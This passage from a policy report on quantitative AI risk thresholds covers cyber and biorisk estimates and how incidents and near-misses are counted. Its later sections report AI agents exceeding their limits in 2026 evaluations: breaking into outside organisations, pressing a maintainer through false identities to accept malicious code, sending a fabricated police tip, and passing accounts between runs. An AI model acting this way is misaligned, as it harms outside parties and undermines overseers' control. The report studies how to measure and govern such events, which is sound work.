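Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use a simpler version of this model to look for minimum thresholds that all companies could share. For cyberattacks they calculate

expected harm = attempts × probability of success × harm per success

for each of ten kinds of attack and add up the results. Their baseline is $500 billion of harm a year worldwide, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. It comes from an earlier estimate that combined surveys of victims in Britain and the United States with global spending on security. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to only $16.6 billion, so a baseline built from reported crime alone would be thirty times smaller.

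Of the ten kinds of attack, password theft has the most attempts. Anterola and colleagues assume 80 million attempts a year, a 10% chance of success and a loss of $10,000 per success, for a total of $80 billion. They then suppose that anyone can use an AI model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. They assume that this increases attempts by 20% and that 12% of the added attempts succeed, for another $19.2 billion. Across all ten kinds of attack, the added losses come to $67.9 billion a year.

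The calculation applies the higher success rate only to the new attempts. If existing thieves also used the model and succeeded 12% of the time, password theft alone would add $35.2 billion. On the other hand, Anterola and colleagues leave out any help AI gives defenders. Most of the $67.9 billion comes from common frauds, where they think defensive AI is most advanced. In one check, they cut the harm from these frauds by three quarters, which left a total of $30.7 billion.

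The harm also depends on who can use the model, so the paper estimates it for different kinds of release:

| Who can use the model | Added harm per year |
|---|---|
| Anyone, as a download | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, through the company's servers | $67.9 billion |
| The same, with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | $0.32 billion |
| The developer's own staff | Under $0.01 billion |

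To keep harm below $1 billion a year, a company would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% (1/67.9) of the public level. This percentage depends heavily on the baseline of $500 billion. With a baseline of $100 billion it would be about 7.4%, and with $1 trillion about 0.74%. Only the $500 billion total is based on outside evidence. Anterola and colleagues chose the amounts for the ten kinds of attack to add up to that total, and they cite no source for the effect of vetting customers. If vetting let through a little over three times as much harm as they assume, release to vetted customers would also exceed the limit. They call the 1.5% a target for auditors to check, and do not claim that any company has achieved it.

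A more serious problem for a threshold is that the dollar figure barely separates dangerous models from older ones. In the paper's calculation, even a model that cannot complete a simulated attack on a company's network adds $49.9 billion of harm. A limit of $1 billion would therefore have blocked the public release of models that companies had been selling for some time.

The $1 billion figure comes from Californian law, where it refers to property damage in a single incident, whereas the $67.9 billion is a total for a year, most of it from small crimes. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and use the legal figure only as a guide to scale. Their tables allow a closer comparison, because they list average costs by kind of attack. Only two of the ten kinds cost more than $1 billion on average: disruption of critical infrastructure, at $3 billion, and the compromise of systems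 across a country, at $10 billion. For these two together, the assumed values imply 0.0026 additional successful attacks a year, or about a 0.26% chance of one in any given year.

The developer in the opening example limited the probability of a loss of $1 billion or more to 1% a year. On these numbers, it could release Mythos Preview to the public, even though the expected harm is 68 times the $1 billion reference. Limiting expected harm instead would reverse the decision.

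The 0.26% also depends heavily on the assumption that every attack of a given kind costs the average amount. The paper puts the average cost of attacks through a software supplier at $500 million and implies that the model would add 0.35 successful ones a year. If one in ten of those cost more than $1 billion, the annual chance would rise to about 3.7%, and the release would fail. To apply an exceedance limit, an analyst has to estimate how harm varies within each kind of attack, but the paper gives only averages.

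Historical data could at least correct the baseline. The same tables imply about seven attacks a year, carried out without help from AI, that each cost $3 billion or more, and anyone can compare that number with the count of such attacks in recent years.

### A cyber floor that does not need the dollars

Anterola and colleagues base their proposed minimum threshold for cyberattacks on a test range rather than on these calculations. The UK AI Security Institute has measured successive models on this range, a simulated company network where a full attack takes 32 steps. No model released before 2026 completed a full attack. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, averaged 16 steps and finished none of its ten attempts. Of two models released in April, GPT-5.5 finished two out of ten attempts, and Mythos Preview finished three out of ten in an earlier evaluation and six out of ten in a more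 recent one.

Under the proposal, a company must add safeguards once its model can complete the whole attack within a fixed computing budget. Higher levels, such as independent attacks on well-defended targets, would come later. The lowest level doesn't depend on the paper's dollar figures, because it is based on a change that testers observed. It would also have treated the two April models alike. In practice, OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 as High and added safeguards. Anthropic had put off setting a cyber threshold in one version of its policy and dropped the category in a later one, so no cyber threshold applied to Mythos Preview.

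Anterola and colleagues worry that a single lucky run could trigger the rule. They therefore require that the lower end of a confidence interval for the completion rate be above zero. The interval they chose, called Clopper–Pearson, is exact. When a model completes at least one run, the lower end is the rate at which that many completions or more would occur only 2.5% of the time. For one completion in ten runs, the lower end L solves

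1 − (1 − L)¹⁰ = 0.025

which gives L ≈ 0.25%. This is above zero, and the same would be true of one completion in a thousand runs. A model with a true rate of zero could never complete the attack, so a single completion is enough to rule that rate out. The statistical condition adds nothing to the plain rule "at least one completion".

A condition that guarded against luck would need a minimum rate above zero. If the lower end of the estimated range had to exceed 5%, a model would need three completions in ten, and GPT-5.5 would not have triggered the rule. The paper avoids such a number because a company could dispute it more easily than the difference between no completions and one.

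The opposite error, missing a model that can complete the attack, deserves more attention. A model that completes the attack 5% of the time has about a 60% chance of failing all ten runs. With sixty runs, that chance falls to about 5%. An auditor who wants to catch such a model should ask for more runs, whatever interval the company reports. The paper requires companies to fix the number of runs in advance but sets no minimum.

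### Biology, where there is little to count

The same method gives no minimum threshold for biological weapons. Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, but they have almost no data for any of them. Sophisticated biological attacks have been too rare for anyone to measure how often people attempt them, how often the attempts succeed or how many people die. Experts can still estimate these numbers, but there is no record to check their estimates against.

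Biological risk also lacks a suitable indicator. The cyber range covers a whole attack, and the best models still sometimes fail it. No biological test has both of these properties and is also accepted by several companies. Models have nearly reached the top score on questions about planning. On a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, the best models score about 52%, against about 22% for experts. The evidence on practical work is more mixed. In Anthropic's own trials, participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without it, and Opus 4.5 raised this to 1.97. Anthropic judged the next model, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful. The trials were small and reported without confidence intervals, so the difference may be noise.

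Some of the later stages need materials, equipment and practical skill, which a chatbot supplies less easily than information. The paper argues that these stages limit the danger even if a model makes planning easy. They do limit the absolute risk, but not the proportion by which easier planning raises it. Suppose, for illustration, that AI raises a novice's chance of making a sound plan from 20% to 80%, while the chance of getting through everything else stays at one in a thousand. The overall chance is the product of the two, so it also quadruples, from 0.02% to 0.08%, though it is still low.

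The paper sketches a future threshold that would apply once a simulation put the increase in the chance of success above a preset multiple, such as two, at the 90th percentile. The example above would exceed that multiple through planning alone, so the paper adds that the increase must come mainly from the practical stages. No company could apply this rule today, because there are no adequate estimates of how much AI helps with those stages. Laboratory automation and AI tools for designing proteins are also starting to make practical stages easier, so any reassurance from their difficulty may not last. Some stages can be completed by several routes, and an attacker needs only one of them to work, so a model that includes only one route will underestimate the risk.

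Experts can also estimate the final harm directly, without dividing an attack into stages. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. They also gave their estimates for various conditions:

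| Condition | Median specialist's estimate for the year |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards were private models with protection against misuse, and a legal duty for companies that make synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

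A regulator could compare these figures directly with a limit. An increase from 0.3% to 1.5% is 1.2 percentage points, or at least 1,200 additional expected deaths a year. That is 120 times the 0.01-point limit that Koessler and colleagues used as an example. On these estimates, the safeguards remove most of the added risk, but even with them the influenza condition adds 0.1 points, ten times the example limit.

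Most participants thought that AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but the Institute and its partner SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. If the specialists' answers are taken literally, the risk for 2028 had already risen to 1.5%. But the specialists may have overestimated how much the test result would matter, as people tend to when they think an achievement is years away. A regulator who had written 1.5% into a rule would have needed to ask them which was the case.

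The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compared forecasts with the result of a randomised trial of whether language models helped people with laboratory work. Generalist forecasters were more accurate than specialists in biosecurity and virology. After seeing the result, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028, and their estimates moved closer together. They had also seen each other's forecasts, so conformity may explain some of that agreement. The forecasters expected the chance of an outbreak to double if a future trial found a fivefold improvement from AI. Such an estimate could help a regulator connect a capability threshold to a risk threshold, because a trial can measure how much AI improves performance.

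### AI research, where the floor is a speed

For AI systems that automate AI research, Anterola and colleagues do not try to estimate harm. Faster progress could worsen many other risks, but it has no specific path to harm that an analyst could break into steps, and nothing like it has happened before. They propose a threshold of progress at five times the normal rate for at least three months.

They derive it from what companies have already accepted. OpenAI's threshold, described earlier, is five times the 2024 pace of progress for several months. Anthropic's involves twice the normal rate, which it describes as two years of progress in one. If "several months" means three, both amount to twelve months of extra progress, OpenAI's over three months and Anthropic's over a year.

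The paper measures progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The score for Anthropic's models rose from 145 in November 2025 to 161 in April 2026, when Mythos Preview appeared. That is 16 points in 134 days, or about 44 points a year. This rate was 2.7 times the earlier trend of about 16 points a year, but still below the threshold.

Outsiders can check this floor from published scores, but it comes late. The improvement from one model to the next happens before the new model can help with research, so by the time the rate reaches five times normal, a more capable system is already available to push it higher. A company could also delay a release to make its progress look slower. The index doesn't identify the cause of faster progress either, so a company that doubled its computing power might cross the threshold without automating anything,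 though the paper argues that faster progress might justify more safeguards whatever the reason.

### Choosing the probability

A regulator cannot determine from any of these models how much risk to accept. Other industries offer precedents, most notably aviation's limit of a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* notes that this equals one such failure in about 114,000 years of continuous flying.

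The OECD and the UK AI Security Institute discussed such limits with people from the nuclear and aviation industries at the AI Action Summit. Their summary, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI: Insights from the AI Action Summit*, has a section headed "Beware the analogy". Participants pointed out that AI is new, that data are scarce, and that a general-purpose system can cause harm in many different ways. Others answered that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss limits for it. That is a fair reply to the point about novelty, but it is less convincing on the variety of uses, since a reactor has only one.

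How strict aviation's number is also depends on its unit. If people ran an AI agent a billion times a year, and each run had a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year would be about 63%. A limit per run could therefore look as strict as aviation's but give people almost no protection.

A better way to apply the aviation limit to AI is to convert it into expected deaths. The fleet in the earlier example, which flew ten million hours a year at that limit, had about a 1% annual chance of a catastrophic failure. If each aircraft carries 200 people and all of them die, the expected number of deaths is two a year. An epidemic that kills 100,000 people would have the same expected deaths at a probability of only 0.002% a year, or one in 50,000. The median specialist in the Forecasting Research Institute's study put the risk of such an epidemic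 at 150 times that level before assuming any particular advance in AI. A regulator could therefore apply such a limit only to the risk that a model adds.

This conversion treats 100,000 deaths in one epidemic as no worse than the same number spread over many crashes. A society that fears large disasters more would set a lower limit, and one that expects AI to save many lives might accept a higher one. Participants in the OECD workshop stressed that thresholds contain such value judgements, which a precise probability can hide.

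Once a regulator has chosen an overall limit, a developer has to translate it into a requirement for its own model, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* outlines how. Suppose the limit is a 1% annual chance of a $1 billion loss, and the scenario the developer has modelled represents a fifth of the total risk. That scenario's share of the limit is 0.2%. If its estimated annual chance without safeguards is 0.5%, the safeguards have to remove at least 60% of the risk, which the developer can then test. The one-fifth share is also an assumption, and a developer that modelled only its least worrying scenario could make almost any release pass by overstating that share.

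Wide uncertainty can make such precise figures misleading. The methodology paper describes an alternative by Wisakanto and colleagues, who place each risk in bands of probability and severity that span orders of magnitude. These bands are easier to defend when experts' estimates differ by a factor of a hundred, but they are too coarse to check a risk against a limit of 0.2%, or to show whether a safeguard that halves the risk has reduced it enough.

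Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine probabilistic estimates with fixed requirements for events they consider unacceptable. Ziosi and colleagues give an example of such a requirement: "no single failure shall cause loss of life". An engineer can check an aircraft's design against this requirement, part by part, without knowing how often each part fails. Touzet and colleagues would like AI developers to meet similar requirements, but nobody can yet inspect a language model this way, because developers train it on data instead of designing its internal parts.

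## Recording incidents and near-misses so that they can be counted

To check a risk model against real events, analysts have to count the events, and the count depends on what they agree to treat as a single event. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute gave advanced AI agents a cybersecurity exercise. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* reports that agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real online projects and people in 10 of the 122 runs. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no harm from any of the actions. An analyst could record this test as 19 incidents by counting actions, as 10 by counting runs, as one by counting the whole exercise, or as none by counting only events that caused harm.

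### The same test under different definitions

On 16 October 2026, three American agencies (NIST, the NSA and CISA) issued voluntary guidance called *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI, as MeriTalk explains.) The document defines a control incident as an occurrence in which one or more AI agents take significant actions that nobody instructed them to take, and that break limits the operator set, either on the task or to keep humans in control. The definition does not require harm. A control near-miss, much as defined earlier, is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident but did not.

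Under this definition, the British test produced incidents because the agents went outside the exercise. It is less clear how many, since one occurrence can involve several agents and actions. An analyst could count each action, each run or the whole evaluation, and could leave out any action that seemed too minor to be "significant".

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that collects news reports of AI failures, uses "incident" only for events that caused actual harm. It calls an event that could plausibly lead to harm a "hazard", so the British test produced hazards but no incidents. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, define a near-miss as an event that could have caused harm but did not. The American agencies define it as a narrowly avoided breach of limits. The eleven events in the opening example, where an agent found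 credentials but never used them, are near-misses under both definitions, but the British test is a near-miss only under Wei and Heim's.

Laws that require companies to report incidents define them more narrowly. California's SB 53 covers four kinds of "critical safety incident". An analysis by the California Assembly lists theft of or tampering with a model's parameters that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. The fourth kind requires no injury. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as a model using deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The agent in the British test deceived a maintainer, not its developer, so the incident would probably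 not qualify. Amendments narrowed the bill by limiting some categories to events that actually result in harm, according to another analysis from the California Legislature.

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, found that the European Union's AI Act also requires reports only of incidents that involve harm, with a partial exception for breaches of fundamental rights. The EU's Code of Practice applies the Act's reporting rules to the most capable general-purpose models. The bill behind New York's RAISE Act provided for reports of "safety incidents" to the state's Attorney General, but the Act does not take effect until January 2027. As of April 2026, Gomez and colleagues knew of no binding AI rules that required companies to report near-misses.

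| Definition | What the British test adds to the count |
|---|---|
| US agencies, counting each action | Up to 19 incidents |
| US agencies, counting each run | Up to 10 incidents |
| US agencies, counting the evaluation as one occurrence | 1 incident |
| OECD | No incidents, at least one hazard |
| Wei and Heim | No harm events, up to 19 near-misses |
| California, SB 53 | Probably nothing |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Probably nothing |
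| New York, RAISE Act | Nothing, since it was not yet in force |

The cause of an agent's behaviour can also determine whether an event is counted. If an attacker hides instructions in a web page and an agent follows them, the American agencies treat the agent's actions as instructed and do not count them as a control incident. This suits an analyst measuring how often agents exceed their instructions unprompted. But TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* calls the exclusion a blind spot that matters to security chiefs whose organisations could become victims. An analyst whose threshold limits total harm would have to add these events back from another record.

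### Four entries from 2026

In the other main events of 2026, agents got into the systems of organisations that had no part in the tests. The break-in at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, during a cybersecurity evaluation of OpenAI's agents. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report.

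On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three organisations during evaluations going back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that code released by one of the models ran on 15 outside systems. TechRadar attributed the breaches to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an evaluation partner, which left the test machines connected to the internet while the models were told they were in an offline simulation.

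OpenAI's agents also gained access to the Medicare portal of Services Australia, the government agency that runs it. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days later.

| Event | Date | Effect | Who disclosed it | Delay | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Break-in at an outside company | Hugging Face, before OpenAI knew its agents were involved | 3 days after the attack ended | Cybersecurity evaluation, supposedly isolated agents |
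| Anthropic's models and three organisations | From April | Three break-ins, code run on 15 outside systems | Anthropic | Three to four months for the earliest | Test connected to the internet by mistake |
| UK AI Security Institute's test | July | No harm found | The institute, on 4 August | Under five weeks | Internet access allowed on purpose, some safeguards off |
| Medicare portal | Mid-2026 | Unauthorised access to a government system | OpenAI | 84 days | Training or evaluation |

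By the OECD's definitions, the table contains three incidents and one hazard if a break-in counts as harm in itself. By the American agencies' definition, it contains at least four incidents. None of the four events involved a reported death, injury or billion-dollar loss, so the three Californian categories that require harm would not cover them.

Neither developers nor victims could have compiled this table alone. Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI had linked it to its own agents, while OpenAI notified Australia about the Medicare portal incident. The American practices recommend that companies set up a channel for outsiders to report such events.

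*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a legal duty to report incidents that happen after deployment. Read literally, this duty would not cover any of these four events, because they happened while companies or a government institute were training or testing models.

### Events with a common cause

TechRadar counts about 30 accounts of unauthorised actions during training or evaluation that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026. The article's author, who co-founded a security company and so has a commercial interest in the subject, puts the true number at more than 80. About half of the events reached an outside party. Part of the difference may come from how events are grouped. For example, Anthropic's 30 July announcement could count as one disclosure, three break-ins or 15 affected systems.

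The right count depends on what the analyst wants to estimate. An analyst estimating damage needs the number of systems broken into, but one estimating how often companies misconfigure a test should count the misconfiguration once, however many break-ins it led to. Counting the three break-ins as separate failures would overstate the amount of independent evidence in the record. If each entry has a label for its cause, analysts can group or separate the entries and use the same record for both estimates.

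The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act already requires financial firms to group events in this way. They add together computer failures that share a root cause before checking whether the total is large enough to report. Gomez and colleagues tested a similar rule on sexualised images of real people that users of the chatbot Grok made without consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. Each image could be judged too minor to report on its own, but the images qualified for international attention when Gomez and colleagues grouped them.

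Some harms do not occur as separate incidents. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% show signs of suicidal planning or intent. For such harms, Gomez and colleagues propose that companies monitor the rate and report an abnormal rise, as banks do with fraud losses. This would first require a shared definition, because OpenAI and Anthropic currently measure overlapping but different things.

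### Who reports, and with what protection

Wei and Heim studied reporting systems in nine American industries, including nuclear power, aviation, rail and health care. Most such systems exist either to learn from failures or to hold someone responsible for them. A company that expects a fine for a mistake has a reason not to report it, so a system meant for learning has to offer protections that a punitive one cannot.

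Mandatory systems usually cover serious harm and can bring in a large share of the reports. Manufacturers who are legally required to report submit about 90% of the entries in MedWatch, the American database of problems with drugs and medical devices. The wording of the requirement also matters. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari of American data breach laws, some of which exempted encrypted data. Under these exemptions, companies did not report a breach even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. After states closed this gap, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

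The best-known voluntary system is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has received more than two million reports since 1975. NASA runs it because NASA does not regulate airlines. Staff remove the names from reports, and, with some exceptions, the regulator cannot use a report to punish the person who sent it. American railways copied the design, also with NASA in charge, but only 23 of about 800 companies took part.

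AI companies may turn out to be more like railways than airlines. Wei and Heim point out that they compete intensely and are reluctant to share technical details, and that the industry has almost no labour unions, which help to run some of aviation's other voluntary programmes. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the American agencies have nonetheless chosen a voluntary arrangement, asking companies to share control incidents and near-misses with NIST and the NSA, neither of which regulates AI companies. But voluntary guidance cannot protect a company from punishment in the way that aviation's rules mostly protect pilots. The article also mentions a Senate bill that would require large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours.

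Engineers inside a company face a similar problem. Wei and Heim found that fear of retaliation is a main reason people don't report, and that it persists even when reports are anonymous. Anonymity also makes it hard to ask follow-up questions, and an event may be counted twice if two engineers each report it without giving their names. A confidential system, in which one trusted office knows who made each report, avoids most of these problems.

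Reports also have to come from enough places. In a European survey of consumers who had problems with products, 81% told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency. A business whose AI agent misbehaves may similarly complain to the firm that sold it the agent, and the developer of the underlying model may never find out.

When a risk threshold depends on recorded incidents, a company can be penalised for honest reporting even without a fine. In the opening example, a release that would otherwise have passed failed because the company had logged eleven near-misses. A company with worse monitoring might have logged only two, in line with its analysts' assumption, and gone ahead with the release. Someone outside the company therefore has to check the monitoring as well as the count. The American agencies recommend that independent auditors assess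 how well a company detects incidents. A regulator could go further and assume a higher rate of events wherever monitoring is poor.

### Reporting before harm occurs

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that near-misses should be shared through voluntary channels. Developers will share early warnings only if they trust that doing so won't lead to penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage. If sharing a near-miss automatically triggered a duty to report it, companies would share less. The Forum also warns that a broad duty would produce so many reports that officials could miss the serious ones.

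The second worry is realistic. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Another estimate is that near-misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events.

The Forum represents the companies that a reporting duty would bind, so it has an interest in the outcome. It also runs a channel of the kind it recommends. In March 2025 its member companies agreed to share information about weaknesses in models, threats to models and dangerous capabilities. The Forum says that the first year of sharing led to concrete improvements in safety and security. A case in which an agent nearly exceeds its limits does not clearly fit any of the three categories, although it could count as evidence of a dangerous capability. Outsiders also cannot count incidents that developers report only to one another.

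Gomez and colleagues argue that companies should have to report some events before anyone knows of harm. A developer may see that its model has helped someone with a biological weapon, or that a thief has copied the model's parameters, but any harm would happen elsewhere and perhaps much later. The police or a hospital might see the harm without knowing that a model was involved. If the law requires reports only after harm is confirmed, the company that noticed the danger has no duty to report it, and the people who could confirm the harm don't know what to look for.

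Gomez and colleagues take their approach from public health. World Health Organization rules require a country to report even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues propose the same rule for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, for theft of a model's parameters and for a developer's loss of control. They found only one reporting trigger in current laws that does not require confirmed harm, SB 53's category for models that deceive their developers.

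When they tested their full set of rules on ten cases, the rules excluded an alleged plot to use ricin, a poison, that Indian authorities had stopped, because nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. The rules first require evidence that AI was a cause, which investigators may not have while there is still time to act. They acknowledge that ten cases are a small sample and that other assessors might have classified some differently.

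The two positions are largely compatible on grave events, since a short list of them would produce few reports and would meet the Forum's demand for definitions precise enough that every company applies them the same way. They differ mainly over ordinary near-misses, such as the eleven in the opening example. A voluntary system may well give engineers fuller accounts of how these happen, but it is much less useful for setting a threshold, because a rise in reports could mean that agents have become more dangerous or that companies have become more willing to report. One compromise is to require companies to submit only the number of near-misses and the amount of use in which they occurred, and to leave the detailed accounts voluntary and free of penalties. Wei and Heim note that near-miss reporting can be mandatory, and that safety researchers agree it should not be punitive.

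### Exposure, detection and delay

Analysts can turn a count of events into a rate only if they know how much activity produced them. The British institute published its number of runs, so readers can calculate that about 8% of them contained an unauthorised action. TechRadar's totals of 30 and 80 come without a number of runs. Thirty events in 10,000 runs would suggest far less reliable agents than thirty in ten million, and an increase from one year to the next might only mean that companies ran more agents.

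Runs are also a crude unit, since one may last ten minutes and another several days. Agent-hours are better for long tasks, but they include many hours in which an agent could not have done damage. In the opening example, the most useful figure would be the number of sessions in which the agent could reach credentials. Interactions between agents also make rates hard to interpret. In the Hugging Face figures, about 700 of 1,200 agents joined the attack, but they were exchanging messages, so one agent's decision may have influenced the others. The figures therefore do not mean that an agent working alone would join 58% of the time.

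Eurasia Review proposes a standard entry for a shared record. It would include the agent's assignment and tools, the action it took beyond them, the evidence, how people detected and contained the event, any effect on third parties, and the conditions under which work resumed. This is a good list for investigators, but counting also requires the number of runs or hours from which the event came. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a NIST workshop in May also asked for common reporting formats. NIST plans to look into this but has set no deadline.

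Records omit events that nobody noticed, but in some industries analysts can estimate how many are missing. One study found that about 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the American regulator's databases, which draw on many overlapping sources. An AI company could estimate what share of violations it records by planting some in its logs and checking how many the monitor catches. If the monitor in the opening example caught 32 of 40 planted violations, or 80%, the company would estimate that there were about fourteen near-misses, rather than the eleven recorded. The true number could be higher, since an agent's real violations may be harder to spot than the ones engineers think to plant.

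Events that people notice may still enter the record late. On 18 July, one of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the police in Philadelphia, and according to TechRadar nobody detected it for 72 days. Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May. An analyst who counted July's events on 1 September would have missed the Philadelphia tip. Until the late reports arrive, any recent month will look safer than it was.

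Stricter deadlines would solve only part of this problem. SB 53 gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat of death or serious injury, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. But a company can't report an event it has not discovered. Evidence can also disappear before the event is reported, because many organisations delete their logs after 90 days. OpenAI notified Australia after 84 days, when logs kept for 90 days would have been six days from deletion.

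### Severity and relevance to the next model

A complete count still treats a trivial breach and a serious one alike unless each entry has a severity score. The American agencies ask each company to score severity its own way and leave a common scale to future work, so one company's level 3 may be another's level 4. A near-miss also needs two scores, one for what happened and one for what could have happened. Gomez and colleagues examined a case in which security researchers found an exposed database belonging to Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, and got into it in under three minutes. The database held about 1.5 million access tokens, which let software log in to other services. The actual harm scored 2 or 3 on a five-point scale, but the potential harm scored 4 or 5. The potential-harm score is more useful for a threshold on catastrophic risk, but it depends on a judgement about what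 an attacker would have done, much like the estimates in a risk model.

Scales can leave out whole kinds of harm. The Grok images scored 3 in several categories of the scale that Gomez and colleagues used, but did not reach 4 in any. None of the scale's descriptions covered loss of dignity, and the scale had no rule for adding up scores across categories.

An analyst also has to judge how far past events apply to the model a company wants to release. The British institute switched off some safeguards and allowed internet access to find out what the agents could do at their most capable, so its 8% is not a failure rate for commercial products. The rate might be far lower with the safeguards on, but a newer model might find ways around limits that stopped the agents in July. If each entry records the model's version, the safeguards in use and the agent's access to tools and networks, an analyst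 can pick out the events whose conditions resemble the planned release. There may be very few of these, and none of the four entries above describes an agent in ordinary use by customers.

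## Turning near-misses into a probability

The simplest way to get a probability from a record is to divide the number of events by the number of opportunities for one to happen. In the July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2%, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). The count could easily have been a few higher or lower by chance. The exact Clopper–Pearson method, which Anterola and colleagues chose for cyber tests, gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 15%.

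The institute found no resulting harm in any run. The observed rate of harm is therefore zero, but 122 runs are too few to show that harm is impossible. For a count of zero, statisticians use the rule of three, which puts the upper 95% limit at about 3 divided by the number of trials. To derive it, suppose each run independently has a probability p of causing harm. The chance of seeing no harm in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

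(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. For 122 runs, the upper limit on p is about 2.5%. If the chance of harm per run were higher than that, 122 runs would include at least one harmful run more than 95% of the time.

For the eleven near-misses in the opening example, where the safeguards worked every time, the rule gives an upper limit of 27% for the chance that the safeguards fail. The exact limit is 24%, as the rule is a poor approximation when n is small. To show that fewer than one run in a million causes harm, a company would need about three million harmless runs.

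### Why the two figures do not describe ordinary use

Neither 8.2% nor 2.5% applies to commercial products, because of the permissive test conditions described earlier. The 8.2% is not even a property of any one model, because it averages over seven of them:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five others | 44 | 0 | 0% |

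If AISI had happened to run Mythos 5 more often, the overall rate would probably have been higher.

The runs were not independent either. One agent left public messages explaining how to reuse its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. An interval of 4% to 15% is too narrow because it is calculated as if the runs were independent. In some runs, AISI had also set up the task incorrectly, and the agent wrongly believed that it could not succeed without going beyond the exercise. Customers also give agents impossible tasks, but nobody knows how often.

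Counting only harm also discards useful information. The maintainer refused the malicious code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI wrote that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance. A count of zero does not distinguish those cases from the 112 runs in which nothing went wrong.

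### How nuclear regulators score a near-miss

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a method for measuring how close an event came to disaster. It has analysed these events, which it calls precursors, since 1979. A review group had recommended in 1978 that the agency make more use of operating records, and the accident at Three Mile Island made this more urgent. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, explains that the programme could start quickly because the law already required plants to report safety failures. The agency also keeps permanent inspectors at each plant, so a company would find it hard to hide an event.

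Analysts first discard the reports of little importance, about 85% of the total. They then match each remaining event to a risk model of the plant by mapping the observed failures onto accident sequences (NRC, 1999). They mark whatever failed as failed, give everything else its usual chance of failing, and calculate the probability of damage to the reactor core. Even barriers that held are given a chance of failing, because the calculated probability would otherwise be zero for every near-miss.

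Suppose, with invented figures, that a storm cuts a plant off from the electricity grid. The plant has two backup generators, each with a 5% chance of failing to start, and if both fail, the crew has a 20% chance of not restoring power in time. The score is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.0005, even if both generators started. If one generator had been away for repair, the score would be 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01, which is twenty times higher, though a plain count of near-misses would treat the two events as equal.

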